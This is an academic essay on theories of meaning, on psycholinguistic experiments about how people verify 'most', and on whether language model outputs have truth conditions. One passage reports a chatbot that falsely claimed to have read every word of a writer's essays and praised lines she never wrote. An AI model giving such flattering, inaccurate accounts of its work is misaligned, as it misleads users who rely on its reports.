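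An argument the philosopher Jerry Fodor made against conceptual roles is at least as troublesome here. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf from an early age, could presumably mean what others mean by "Water tastes great", although her evidence included no sights or sounds. If she could also mean what others mean by "cat", the word's meaning cannot consist of records of how cats look and sound. Barsalou could answer that she had touch and smell, and that her concept only had to be similar enough to other people's. Words with no characteristic look or sound need a different explanation. For "true", Barsalou appealed to the experience of comparing what one has imagined with what one then sees.

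Perceptual records also do not determine what a word refers to, as Coelho Mollo and Millière objected to Harnad. A stored impression of Felix resembles his twin brother just as well. But mentalists do not have to accept that meanings consist of such records. Knowlton, Trueswell and Papafragou (2023), in *Keeping quantifier meaning in mind*, treat meanings as separate mental representations that non-linguistic systems, such as those for perceiving groups of objects, can use.

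### Translation into Markerese

In *General Semantics*, Lewis objected to linguists, including Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal, who described meanings with "semantic markers". For example, "bachelor" might get the markers HUMAN, ADULT, MALE and UNMARRIED, and "cat" might get ANIMAL and FELINE. Lewis pointed out that markers are themselves symbols, in a language he called Semantic Markerese. Assigning markers to an English sentence translates it into that language, and someone can know the translation without knowing the conditions under which the sentence is true.

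A reader who learns that "cat" becomes ANIMAL, FELINE may feel she has learned its meaning, but only because she reads the capitals as English. If she knew no Latin, she would learn nothing about cats from a Latin translation. "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics", Lewis wrote. He allowed that the designers of Markerese might give it useful features, such as freedom from ambiguity, that would make it easier to do "real semantics" for the code, but someone would still have to do it.

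Fodor made a similar complaint about theories that identify meanings with procedures for handling symbols. He compared them to a theory on which the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" is a set of directions to a library book containing that sentence. Anyone who follows the directions finds only more symbols, like Harnad's learner with the Chinese-Chinese dictionary.

Part of Lewis's objection does not apply to minds. A linguist has to understand Markerese to use it, but a thinker doesn't read her own thoughts. Block distinguishes the inherited meaning of marks on a page, which a reader has to translate into thought, from the autonomous meaning of representations in the brain, which need no translation. A mental code therefore needs no reader inside the head, though a theory of it still has to explain why the mental symbol CAT is about cats.

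One reply is that CAT gets its content from its role in thought. Block argues that a symbol's role is distinct from the symbol itself, so describing the role does more than supply another symbol. This explains how a thinker differs from a printed list of markers, since her CAT affects what she infers and does. But the Twin Earth case shows that a role inside the head can stay the same while the reference changes, so these roles cannot fully explain the symbol's content.

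Others appeal to causes. Roughly, the mental representation CAT is about cats because cats cause people to think it in the right way. Fodor suggested that a blind person and a sighted one share the concept of water because both have representations with suitable causal links to water. Such an account would supply the relation to the world that Lewis found missing, but it has to specify which causal links count. A fox at dusk may also cause someone to think CAT, and unless the theory counts that as a mistake, that person's CAT would apply correctly to both cats and foxes at dusk.

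Pietroski can reply that Lewis is asking for a different theory. A theory of linguistic meaning describes the instructions, and a theory of content explains how the resulting thoughts relate to the world. In *Character Before Content*, Pietroski combines Chomsky's internalist conception of meaning with the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's externalist account of content. Lewis also divided the subject in two, but he counted the relation between symbols and the world as part of semantics. Pietroski's position is consistent but incomplete, because without a theory of content, his account of the instructions doesn't explain how the friend in the other room learned that at least 16 of the dots were blue.

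Lewis's theory is incomplete in the opposite direction. His meanings are abstract functions, and Block asks how a brain can grasp one and how grasping it can have physical effects. For example, a contestant can win a quiz show by knowing what an obscure word means, and the function alone doesn't explain how. Lewis left these questions to the study of language users, much as Pietroski leaves reference to a theory of content.

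### Whether two people share a meaning

If every inference a person is disposed to make with "cat" counts towards its meaning, then no two people mean the same thing by the word, because their beliefs about cats are never exactly the same and so neither are their inferences. A vet may infer from "Felix is an old cat" that Felix's kidneys need checking, and a man with a cat allergy may infer from "Felix is a cat" that he should leave the room. The differences also spread to other words, since the vet uses "kidney" in inferences that the man has never made.

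Holism is the view that a word's meaning depends on all its inferential connections. If it is right, the vet and the man cannot strictly disagree about whether Felix is a cat, and each changes what they mean by "cat" whenever they learn something about cats. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that no workable psychological account of meaning could be holistic.

One remedy is to count only some inferences, such as the one from "cat" to "animal". Traditionally, these are the analytic inferences, which are valid by virtue of meaning alone, but the philosopher W. V. Quine challenged the idea that they form a distinct class. Block adds that counting only analytic inferences would give "cat" and "dog" the same meaning. Other philosophers would count the inferences that people find immediately compelling, or the patterns that explain the rest of a word's use. Using immediately compelling inferences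 works well for "and", but there is no agreed list of them for "cat".

Block's preferred reply is to ask how similar two meanings are, along many dimensions, instead of whether they are the same. The vet and the man both infer that Felix is an animal, that he has fur and that he probably hunts mice. These shared inferences may be enough for them to disagree about him, and for a psychologist to generalise about both of them. Block compares the change to decision theory, which replaces the division between believing and not believing with degrees of belief.

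The similarity is hard to measure. Suppose the vet and the man each make 100 inferences with "cat" and 90 of them match, so that their meanings seem 90 per cent alike. Counting the inference to "animal" as a match assumes that both mean the same by "animal", which holists deny. A two-factor theorist can start by matching words that refer to the same things, since both people use "animal" for animals. She could also compare the overall pattern of connections in two systems without first matching their parts, and anyone who claims that language models learn human conceptual roles would need a method like this. Block himself offered no criterion for sameness of role and regarded conceptual role semantics as a framework that still needed a theory.

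Fodor and Lepore also argued that the role of a phrase is not determined by the roles of its words, as its meaning should be by their meanings. A superstitious person may infer bad luck from "black cat" but not from "black" or "cat" alone, so the phrase has a role that its words do not have separately. Block, discussing a similar case, replies that a theorist can exclude such inferences from the meaning. The theorist could also include in the role of "cat" everything it does in combination with "black". The role of the phrase would then depend on the roles of its words, but a role that already covers every combination does not explain how a speaker understands a new one.

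Jackendoff and Barsalou have a similar problem, because conceptual structures and simulators presumably differ from person to person. Pietroski has less difficulty, since two people can share an instruction even if they store different concepts at the address it points to. But he still needs to explain when their concepts are alike.

### Truth conditions as a product of meanings

Suppose a tenant tells her landlord, "Felix is a cat." On Pietroski's account, the word "cat" directs the landlord to an address, and the situation leads him to the concept of a house cat instead of the zoologist's concept. He builds a thought that is true if and only if Felix is a house cat. The truth condition therefore depends on both the meaning and the situation. Block can make the truth condition part of the meaning itself, because his external factor may simply be a truth condition.

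Knowlton and colleagues also keep the formulas of truth-conditional semantics, but they treat them as hypotheses about psychology. In a standard formula for "every frog is green", the set of frogs is a subset of the set of green things. A truth-conditional theorist asks whether this gives the right truth condition. Knowlton and colleagues also ask whether speakers represent two sets and relate them. They hold that the thought a speaker builds may be true or false but need not be either. Some mentalists reject more of the truth-conditional approach. Many cognitive linguists, for example, think precise formulas are a poor match for vague and overlapping concepts.

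The philosopher Michael Glanzberg (2020), in *But Without …?*, suggests a compromise. He agrees with Pietroski that a word such as "cat" points to a concept from outside the language system. People can add such words whenever they need them, as they did with "transistor", but they cannot add a new tense or a new quantifier like "most" in the same way. Glanzberg thinks the meanings of these grammatical words belong to grammar, and that truth-conditional semantics has the right tools to describe them. On Pietroski's view, these words access concepts too, though perhaps of a special kind. Yet the two largely agree about what quantifiers mean, and Glanzberg reports that people keep asking him what the difference between the theories amounts to.

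Philosophers still disagree about whether sentences or only thoughts have truth conditions, but the two sides are fairly close, since *Character Before Content* allows that meanings constrain truth conditions. It is easier to test whether two ways of specifying the same truth condition count as two meanings. If one specification is part of the meaning of "most", speakers should tend to follow it even when another procedure would give them better answers. Psychologists have tested this with pictures of dots.

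## How experiments on "most" separate meanings with the same truth conditions

There are at least three ways to specify the truth condition of "Most of the dots are blue". As before, D is the set of dots in the picture and B is the set of blue things.

1. Direct comparison: |D ∩ B| > |D − B|. The blue dots outnumber the dots that are not blue.
2. Subtraction: |D ∩ B| > |D| − |D ∩ B|. The blue dots outnumber what remains after taking their number away from the total.
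3. Pairing: every dot that is not blue can have a blue partner of its own, with at least one blue dot to spare.

With 22 blue dots and 9 yellow ones, a viewer who uses pairing matches each yellow dot with a blue one and has 13 blue dots left over. For any finite number of dots, all three procedures give the same answer if the viewer makes no mistakes.

*The Meaning of 'Most'* (Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues, 2009) imagines two speakers, Alex and Bob. Alex learned "most" as a comparison of numbers, while Bob, who cannot count, learned it as pairing. They never disagree about whether a sentence with "most" is true, so ordinary conversation would not reveal the difference. But they might make different mistakes if they had to judge such sentences against pictures shown for only a fifth of a second.

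To infer meanings from speakers' mistakes, Lidz and colleagues propose the Interface Transparency Thesis, which holds that speakers are biased towards verifying a sentence by directly carrying out the operations in their mental specification of its truth condition. For example, someone who specifies "most" by subtraction should tend to estimate the total number of dots, even when she could just estimate the yellow ones. This is only a bias, so she may still count the dots or ask a neighbour. The thesis is therefore easiest to test when several procedures are available and the experimenter knows how well each would work.

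### Estimating without counting

When people see dots too briefly to count them, they estimate the number using the approximate number system, which human infants, rats and pigeons also have. The noise in these estimates grows in proportion to the quantity, so telling 6 things from 12 is as easy as telling 60 from 120. Adults who repeatedly see a flash of 25 dots say "twenty-five" most often, but sometimes "twenty" or "thirty".

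Psychologists model each estimate as a random draw from a bell curve. The curve's mean is the true number n, and its standard deviation is w × n, where w is the person's Weber fraction. A higher w means worse discrimination. To compare two sets directly, the person in effect subtracts one estimate from the other and checks whether the result is above zero. If n₂ is the larger number and n₁ the smaller, the probability of a correct answer is

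P(correct) = Φ((n₂ − n₁) / (w√(n₁² + n₂²)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose that w is 0.3 and that the errors in different estimates are independent. The standard deviation is 6.6 for the estimate of the 22 blue dots and 2.7 for the estimate of the 9 yellow dots. The difference between the estimates is 13 on average, with a standard deviation of √(6.6² + 2.7²), or about 7.1. Its mean is 1.82 standard deviations above zero, so direct comparison gives the right answer about 97 per cent of the time.

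A viewer who subtracts has to estimate the total of 31 dots, and that estimate has a standard deviation of 9.3. If she estimates the blue dots again for the subtraction, the final comparison has a standard deviation of √(6.6² + 6.6² + 9.3²), or about 13.2, and her accuracy falls to about 84 per cent. If she reuses her first estimate of the blue dots, any error in it counts twice, and her accuracy falls to 79 per cent. These figures only illustrate how subtraction adds noise. A w of 0.3 is too high for a model that already includes the subtraction, as the published results will show.

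Pairing doesn't require estimating quantity. A viewer who pairs accurately should do as well with 10 blue dots and 9 yellow ones as with 22 and 9. But she should do better when blue and yellow dots are already side by side, because they are easier to match.

Varying the number of colours provides another test. Blue dots stand out at a glance, but people cannot attend to "the dots that are not blue" as a single group when those dots have several colours. They could estimate each of the other colours and add the results, but in 2006 the psychologist Justin Halberda and two colleagues found that a typical adult could estimate only the total and two of the colours from one flash. Subtracting the number of blue dots from the total requires only those two estimates, however many other colours there are.

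| Specification | If the two numbers are closer | If there are more colours | If the dots are in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | More errors | Many more errors beyond two or three colours | No change |
| Subtraction | More errors, and more than direct comparison with two colours | No change | No change |
| Pairing | Little change if the viewer pairs accurately | No clear prediction | Fewer errors |

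### Pairs, columns and five colours

Pietroski and colleagues first tested pairing, an attractive hypothesis partly because some children who seem to lack exact number concepts still seem to understand "most". They recruited 12 adults, though their statistics imply that only 10 entered the main analysis. Each adult saw 360 displays of yellow and blue dots for 200 milliseconds each and answered the question "Are most of the dots yellow?" for every display. Each display had between 5 and 17 dots of each colour, and the ratio of the smaller set to the larger ranged from about 1:2 to 9:10. On half of the displays, the two colours covered the same total area, so participants could not use area as a substitute for number.

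The dots came in four arrangements. The Weber fraction that best fitted the answers was .32 when the dots were scattered at random and .33 when each dot of the smaller set lay beside a partner of the other colour, so the pairs did not help. It was .30 when the pairs stood in rows with the colours mixed between two columns. People did much better only when each colour had its own column, where the fitted value was .04. This is close to the .03 that other researchers have found for judging which of two lines is longer, so participants probably compared the lengths of the columns.

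People can pair dots in 200 milliseconds. The researchers showed scattered pairs to 24 other people and asked them for the colour of the dots without partners. This group did much better than the people who had judged "most", with a fitted Weber fraction of .11. Pairing would therefore have improved the answers about "most", but people didn't use it.

A viewer who paired dots carelessly, skipping some and using others twice, would also make more mistakes when the numbers were close. But her mistakes should tend to cancel out in larger displays with the same ratio, so she should do better on 12 against 16 than on 6 against 8. The participants instead did slightly worse as the number of dots grew. These results are good evidence that they were not pairing. Someone could still understand "most" in terms of pairing and answer by estimating the numbers, but she would have to convert a claim about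 partners into a claim about numbers. Pietroski and colleagues point out that this removes much of the appeal of pairing, which was that it did not require numbers.

Lidz and colleagues then compared the two specifications that use numbers. Twelve adults answered "Are most of the dots blue?" for 400 displays, each shown for 150 milliseconds. The dots had two to five colours, always including blue, and the ratios ranged from 1:2 to 7:8. Accuracy declined as the ratio approached 1:1, but the number of colours made no detectable difference (F(3,33) = 0.276, p = .842). The fitted Weber fractions were .290, .320, .283 and .316 for two, three, four and five colours. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small effect, but if they had estimated each colour separately and added the estimates, their accuracy with five colours should have dropped nearly to chance, which is a large enough effect to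 detect with twelve people.

The two-colour displays matter most for the Interface Transparency Thesis because viewers could compare the blue dots directly with the yellow ones. Adults who make direct comparisons typically have a Weber fraction of about .11 to .14, much better than the .290 in the experiment. Lidz and colleagues conclude that people subtracted even when a more accurate procedure was available. They suggest that this bias makes sense for a word used so generally, since subtraction works however varied the remaining things are.

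The 84 per cent in the example is too low because the published w values near .3 come from the formula for direct comparison, so they already include any noise that subtraction adds. In an appendix, Lidz and colleagues modelled the subtraction explicitly and fitted the answers well with a w of .17. If the estimates are independent, subtraction with that w gives about 96 per cent for 22 and 9, close to the 97 per cent that direct comparison gives with a w of .3. The two models agree because subtraction multiplies the noise by √3, or about 1.73, when the two sets are nearly equal, which turns a w of .17 into an apparent .29.

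This fit does not prove that people subtracted. Lidz and colleagues acknowledge that people may turn their estimates into number words, such as "sixteen" and "twelve", before comparing them, and adults who do this have Weber fractions between .14 and .35. That could explain a value of .3 without subtraction, though it doesn't explain why people did no better with two colours than with five. A better test would use a second word that requires the same kind of estimate but has a different specification.

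### "More" and "most"

Knowlton and colleagues compared "most" with "more". When every dot is either blue or yellow, "More of the dots are blue" and "Most of the dots are blue" are true of the same pictures. In six experiments, the researchers tested the hypothesis that "more" compares the blue dots with the yellow dots, as two separate groups, while "most" compares the blue dots with all the dots.

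In the first experiment, 80 adults chose which of two pictures was a better example of a sentence. Both pictures had the same numbers of blue and yellow dots, but the colours were mixed together in one and separated in the other. People tended to choose the mixed picture for "most of the dots are blue" and the separated one for "there are more blue dots than yellow dots" (χ² = 12.93, p < .001). Only the sentence with "more" mentions yellow dots, so to test whether this explained the difference, 40 other people saw sentences with "some" that mentioned either one colour or both. Their choices did not differ significantly between the two kinds of sentence (χ² = 1.95, p = .16). In the second experiment, 93 students saw one picture and chose between the "most" and "more" sentences, and they showed the same preference (χ² = 5.73, p < .05).

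In the third experiment, 200 adults placed dots on a tablet to make a sentence true. Adults given a sentence with "more" tended to make two clusters, while those given "most" tended to make a single mixed one. The difference was significant in all five versions of the task (p < .001 in each), including versions in which the sentences mentioned the same colours. The fourth experiment found the same pattern in 77 children aged four to eight, after the researchers excluded 17 who had heard "most" and placed no yellow dots. The test statistic for the children is very large (t = 19.9), but its degrees of freedom (about 2,192) suggest that the analysis treated each dot as a separate observation, even though each child placed many. If so, the statistic exaggerates the strength of the evidence.

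The fifth experiment tested memory. Children aged four to eight saw a picture and answered a question containing either "more" or "most", such as "Did the blue team paint most of the dots?" The picture then disappeared, and the child touched the place where the middle of the blue or yellow dots had been. If "more" directs attention to both colours, children should remember the middle of the yellow dots better after "more" than after "most", even though the question mentioned only blue. The results for 236 children fitted this prediction, but the effect was modest (t = 2.1, p < .05).

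The sixth experiment tested whether a word can lead people to use a worse procedure, which these preferences and memories don't yet show. In it, 68 adults judged either "The blue team painted more of the dots" or the same sentence with "most", with the yellow team replacing the blue team in some versions. Each person saw 100 displays for 200 milliseconds each. People who judged "more" sentences were more accurate than people who judged "most" sentences (F(1,66) = 10.9, p < .01), and their advantage held at every level of difficulty. The fitted Weber fractions were .20 for "more" and .24 for "most". Response times were similar, at 1,219 and 1,254 milliseconds, so the "most" group had not just traded accuracy for speed.

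For 22 and 9 dots, these values predict about 99.7 per cent correct with "more" and 98.9 per cent with "most". When Knowlton and colleagues added a parameter for blinks, slips and guesses, the best-fitting values were .18 with 2.5 per cent guessing for "more" and .22 with 5 per cent for "most". With these values, the predictions are 98.6 and 96.9 per cent. Both gaps are much smaller than the one in the illustration, between 97 and 84 per cent.

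It is also smaller than the simple subtraction model predicts. If the people with "most" had the same underlying w of .20 and all of them subtracted, their results on nearly equal displays should look like direct comparison with a w of about .35. The fitted value was only .24. Perhaps only some of them subtracted, or they subtracted only sometimes, or the errors in their estimates were not independent. A viewer who overestimates the blue dots may also overestimate the total, and the two errors would partly cancel. The experiment supports a difference in procedure between the two words more firmly than it supports this exact subtraction model.

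Different people judged "more" and "most", so the experiment cannot show whether each speaker treats the two words differently. Shah, Knowlton and colleagues (2025), in *Uniformity of verification strategies within and across individuals*, had 30 people judge 100 displays with "most" on one day and 100 with "more" on another. They used each person's scores to compare two models. In one, people compared directly for both words, but their acuity could change between days. In the other, they used subtraction for "most", and their acuity stayed the same. The subtraction model did better for every person, with a relative likelihood of at least .7 and an average of .809.

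This makes it less likely that the earlier results came from a few unusual speakers. However, the displays for "most" had several colours, while those for "more" had only two. Direct comparison is hard or impossible with several colours, so people may have subtracted because of the display, whatever the word meant to them. Using the same two-colour displays for both words would test whether individuals choose the less accurate procedure for "most".

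Researchers have extended the method to "each" and "every". "Each dot is blue" and "Every dot is blue" are true of the same pictures, but a speaker could think of the dots one at a time or as a group. In 2022, Knowlton, Pietroski and two colleagues reported that people estimated the number of dots a sentence was about more accurately when the sentence they had just judged used "every" rather than "each". They concluded that "every" leads people to represent the dots as a group, while "each" leads them to represent individual dots.

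### People who count, pair or go by area

Judging "most" in hundreds of very short trials is unlike ordinary use of the word. Register, Mollica and Piantadosi, in *Semantic verification is flexible and sensitive to context*, suspected that such trials push people towards quick estimates. They gave 316 people a single picture each, with no time limit, and asked them afterwards how they had decided. The majority colour was ahead by one dot, either 10 to 9 or 20 to 19.

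The strategies people reported varied with the picture. Almost half of those who saw a small mixed display reported counting, but more people estimated when the sets were larger. When the dots came in pairs, about 20 per cent of those who saw the larger sets reported pairing them, and some people who saw lines of dots compared the lengths. In a second experiment, people judged either 4 or 20 pictures. Fewer people counted when they had 20 to judge, and ten said they had started by counting and then switched to estimation.

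A third experiment showed three times as many dots in one colour as in the other, but the less numerous dots covered three times the total area. Asked "Which has most? Yellow or Blue?", about a quarter of the participants chose the colour with the larger area. In a fourth experiment, people read short descriptions and judged sentences with "most". They performed above chance with percentages, comparisons of size and general knowledge, and in most cases were about as fast and accurate as with explicit numbers. Register and colleagues conclude that no single formula is likely to describe how people work out "most".

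The strategies depend on the task, but the Interface Transparency Thesis allows for this because it describes a bias, not a fixed routine. The results also partly agree with those of Pietroski and colleagues, since people generally preferred number to pairing even when the dots came in pairs. Someone who says "I counted" may have counted the blue dots and the yellow dots, or the blue dots and the total, so we can't tell from her report which specification she has.

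The pressure of many trials also does not explain why people would subtract. On a two-colour display, comparing blue with yellow takes fewer steps and is more accurate, so someone who only wanted to finish quickly would have no reason to estimate the total. The objection is stronger against the idea of a default procedure. If supporters of the thesis attribute every departure from the default to context, no result could count against them. They therefore have to specify in advance when the bias should outweigh convenience, as Lidz and colleagues did for two-colour displays.

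### Whether "most" has another truth condition

Other critics question whether participants were all judging the same truth condition. In 2015, Hadas Kotek, Yasutada Sudo and Martin Hackl argued that "Most of the dots are blue" is ambiguous. Besides its usual reading, they think it can mean that there are more blue dots than dots of any other single colour. If there are 9 blue, 6 yellow and 5 red dots, the sentence is false on the usual reading but true on the second.

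Participants could look at the dots for as long as they liked. They answered "true" more often for 9 blue, 6 yellow and 5 red dots than for 9 blue, 10 yellow and 1 red, although fewer than half of the 20 dots were blue both times. In almost every case where only the second reading was true, fewer than half of the answers were "true". Kotek and colleagues suggested that only some speakers have the second reading, and classified 56 of their 135 participants as such speakers.

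*On how verification tasks are related to verification procedures*, a reply by Hunter, Lidz and colleagues, distinguishes the truth condition a speaker has in mind from the procedure she uses to check it. Unlimited viewing suits studies of truth conditions, but it allows too many procedures for an experimenter to tell them apart. A 150-millisecond display rules out nearly all of them, though with two colours both direct comparison and subtraction remain possible. The argument for subtraction therefore relies partly on the time limit.

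Hunter and colleagues also doubt the ambiguity. If a word is ambiguous, people can both affirm and deny the same sentence without contradicting themselves. For example, someone who walked to the river but did no banking can both affirm and deny that she went to the bank. If "most" had two readings, the judge of a painting contest should likewise be able to both affirm and deny that most of the dots are blue. Hunter and colleagues suggest this as a more direct test of the ambiguity, but they leave its result open.

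Kotek and colleagues also objected that Lidz's participants judged the same sentence throughout the experiment. This may have led them to use subtraction for every display, because it worked for any number of colours. Hunter and colleagues answer that people performed at a similar level in the experiment on pairing, which used only two colours. The sixth experiment by Knowlton and colleagues is a better answer, since it also used only two colours and found a difference between the words.

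A third challenge concerns "more than half". In an experiment by Hackl that Lidz and colleagues describe, people pressed a key to reveal the colours of a few dots at a time. They moved from one set of dots to the next faster when judging "most" than when judging "more than half", although their accuracy and total times were similar. Hackl took this as evidence that the two expressions specify one truth condition differently, with "more than half" calling for a comparison with half of the total:

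|D ∩ B| > ½|D|

But "most" and "more than half" may not have the same truth conditions. Writers rarely use "most" for proportions between 50 and 55 per cent, and in one experiment people's average threshold was 53 per cent for "most" and 50 per cent for "more than half". In *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, Denić and Szymanik tested whether the higher threshold comes only from an inference that listeners add to the literal meaning. Such inferences normally disappear under negation. For example, "John ate a cookie or an apple" suggests that he did not eat both, but "John didn't eat a cookie or an apple" is false if he ate both.

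Denić and Szymanik found in two experiments that "most" kept its higher threshold under negation. Participants read, for example, what percentage of the "birlers" were "enciad" (both invented words), then judged the sentence "It is not the case that most of the birlers are enciad". Denić and Szymanik conclude that the threshold is part of the truth condition of "most". If they are right, the difference Hackl found may come from what "most" and "more than half" require, not from how speakers represent a shared requirement.

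A higher threshold for "most" might also explain part of the difference between "more" and "most". The hardest displays in the sixth experiment had 25 dots of one colour and 24 of the other, a majority of 51 per cent. A participant with a threshold of 53 per cent would reject "most" there, and the researchers would count this as an error. But that threshold corresponds to a ratio of about 1.13, so it would affect only the hardest of the five levels of difficulty, and participants did worse with "most" than with "more" at every level. In the running example, 71 per cent of the dots are blue, far above the threshold.

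Pietroski and colleagues had considered a similar objection. When each colour had its own column, people accepted "most" for 10 yellow dots and 9 blue ones in 94 per cent of trials. On the other arrangements, accuracy did not fall further below the model's predictions as the numbers got closer. This suggests people used a threshold near 50 per cent for the dots, even if they use a higher one elsewhere. Researchers could check the sixth experiment by analysing errors on true and false sentences separately. A higher threshold should produce more errors on true sentences and fewer on false ones, while extra noise from subtraction should produce more errors on both.

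### Holding vision and number fixed

To draw conclusions about meaning from these mistakes, researchers have to assume that they understand memory, attention and the approximate number system well enough to hold them fixed while varying the word. Knowlton and colleagues state this assumption and think it is reasonable for a few words, such as "most", because psychologists have studied the relevant systems independently. It would be much harder to justify for "cat", which makes one person think of a comforting companion and another think of an allergic reaction.

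The argument from several colours assumes that people can't attend to all the non-blue dots at once. If they could, direct comparison would work with any number of colours, and the lack of a colour effect would no longer favour subtraction. The expected Weber fraction is also uncertain. Knowlton's participants scored .20 with "more", where they were supposedly making a direct comparison, which is worse than the .11 to .14 that Lidz and colleagues took as typical.

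Comparing two words on the same displays is safer, because a mistake in the model of vision should affect the results for both. But it still assumes that the words don't differ in some other relevant way. For instance, people may have often heard "most" used of mixed crowds and might choose a mixed picture out of habit. A strict truth-conditional theorist could also accept that "most" prompts people to subtract but deny that subtraction is part of its meaning.

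Knowlton and colleagues give a partial answer based on how children learn the word. A child who notices only when sentences with "most" are true cannot discover that adults specify the word by subtraction, because direct comparison and pairing fit the same observations. Yet the children in their experiments, about six years old on average, already showed the adult preferences. Something besides truth conditions must therefore lead learners to represent the word in the same way, perhaps built-in limits on the representations they consider or subtler clues in what they hear. A theorist can still decline to call that representation a meaning, but she needs it to explain what English speakers have learned. The evidence for it comes from people, whose number sense psychologists had already measured in other tasks. Anyone who ran the dot experiments on a neural network would first need similar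 measurements of the network.

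## Whether a language model's sentences have truth conditions

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a page has 22 blue dots and 9 yellow ones, and asks which colour most of them are. The chatbot replies, "Most of the dots are blue." If a friend had written this, the sentence would be true if and only if the blue dots on that page outnumbered the rest. On the truth-conditional account, the chatbot's sentence means what the friend's would mean only if it has the same truth condition, and it means nothing if it has no truth condition.

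People who complain about chatbots usually assume that the chatbots' sentences have truth conditions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT claimed to have read every word and praised lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call this output false only if we take it to make claims about her essays. A sceptic can reply that Guinzburg supplied the claims herself by reading the output as if a person had written it.

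### An octopus on the telegraph line

Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone, who never connects the words to the things they refer to. But the dictionary contains many true sentences, and if the learner copied one without understanding it, her copy would presumably be true as well. Harnad's grounding problem therefore leaves open whether a system that understands nothing can produce sentences with truth conditions.

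In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a similar worry about language models. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the speakers write about, but it is very good at finding patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. When A describes a coconut catapult she has built, the octopus can reply with the kind of praise B used to send. Then A reports that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus cannot work out a useful answer because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They conclude that a system trained only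 on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

The bear example is a weak point when the octopus story is applied to present-day models. The octopus has overheard only two people's telegrams, whereas a model's training text may well include advice about bears, which it could adapt. Bender and Koller could say that this advice also came from patterns in form. But then their conclusion would depend on the claim that nothing connects the octopus's word "bear" to bears, rather than on whether the octopus fails, and the octopus did learn the word from people who used it for bears. If it sends A the message "Bears can swim", A seems to receive a true message, whatever the octopus understands.

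### The argument from missing intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) would deny that A has received a true message. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

One of Hattangadi and Schoubye's examples is "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita says this because she mistakes something in the window for the flying animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that kind of bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, the meaning of "bat" here depends on what she intended, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

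Other sentences leave more to settle. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with boys of his age, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Hattangadi and Schoubye argue more generally that any string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to attach her words to one set of conventions. They do not think she does this consciously. Her intention can consist in her concept of the animal leading her to say "bat".

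They give several reasons why a language model lacks even such undemanding intentions. Its tokens are frequent strings of characters, which may not be units of meaning. It has the same list of numbers for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about. The network has no information that its numbers stand for words, since the same architecture can process protein sequences or brain scans. Developers train it to predict tokens, so if it has any beliefs or intentions, they are about tokens.

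The point about "bat" holds only for the network's input. Later layers recompute the numbers using the surrounding words, and Stone and Stojnić cite experiments in which the recomputed numbers distinguish a word's senses. The argument from training resembles what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because it infers what a network does from what developers trained it to do. The network has no information about what its numbers stand for, but a nerve cell also has no information about whether its input came from an eye or an ear, and people can still think about what they see. Even if a model has one pattern of numbers for the animal and another for the sports equipment, it is harder to explain what makes one of those patterns about animals.

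Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They compare a chatbot's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." A passer-by may read a meaning into the trail, but she will agree that the ant said nothing. Hattangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she reads into it "ersatz meaning". If a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat can, the user takes "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the answer relevant, and may gain knowledge as a result.

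The comparison with the ant doesn't explain why chatbots are so much more useful. An ant's trail, read as an ordinary sentence, would be true only by luck, but a chatbot's sentences read that way are true much more often than luck would explain. This must be partly because the people who wrote the training text used "bat" to talk about bats. Externalists base their answer on this history.

### Chains of names

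The externalist answer starts from Saul Kripke's account of names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). It can be set out in five steps.

1. Someone gives a thing a name. For example, Giuseppe Peano's parents named their son.
2. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, and each new user's reference depends on the earlier ones.
3. A later user needs no true beliefs about the bearer. Suppose Lucy has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved it.
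4. A language model's training text contains "Peano" as written by people in the chain.
5. If the model's output continues the chain, its "Peano" refers to Peano too.

Hattangadi and Schoubye take the example of Lucy from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who use it to answer the claim that models have access only to form. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model receives forms "with particular histories of meaningful use", and that these histories are enough to give the words their reference.

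The fifth step is the controversial one because Kripke required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she breaks the chain. A language model may be unable to form the required intention.

Mandelkern and Linzen answer that any such intention must be very slight, no more than a general intention to belong to a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that a model can have this intention, but they see none against it either. In *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, Steffen Koch grants that a model has no intentions and replaces them with its design. In his view, people's intentions matter because they ensure that a name continues to refer to the same thing, and a model's design does this because its developers built it to use words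 as they are used in its training text. Jessica Pepp goes further and drops the requirement of an intention, so that a suitable history can give a word its reference by itself. Emma Borg appeals instead to deference, in which a speaker lets others determine what her words refer to, as most of us do with technical terms.

Hattangadi and Schoubye object that deferring also requires an intention. They say Lucy's intention consists in her having acquired a concept of Peano from the website, which then leads her to use his name. A model that could acquire concepts from text might meet this modest requirement, so their objection depends on their claim that models have no such concepts.

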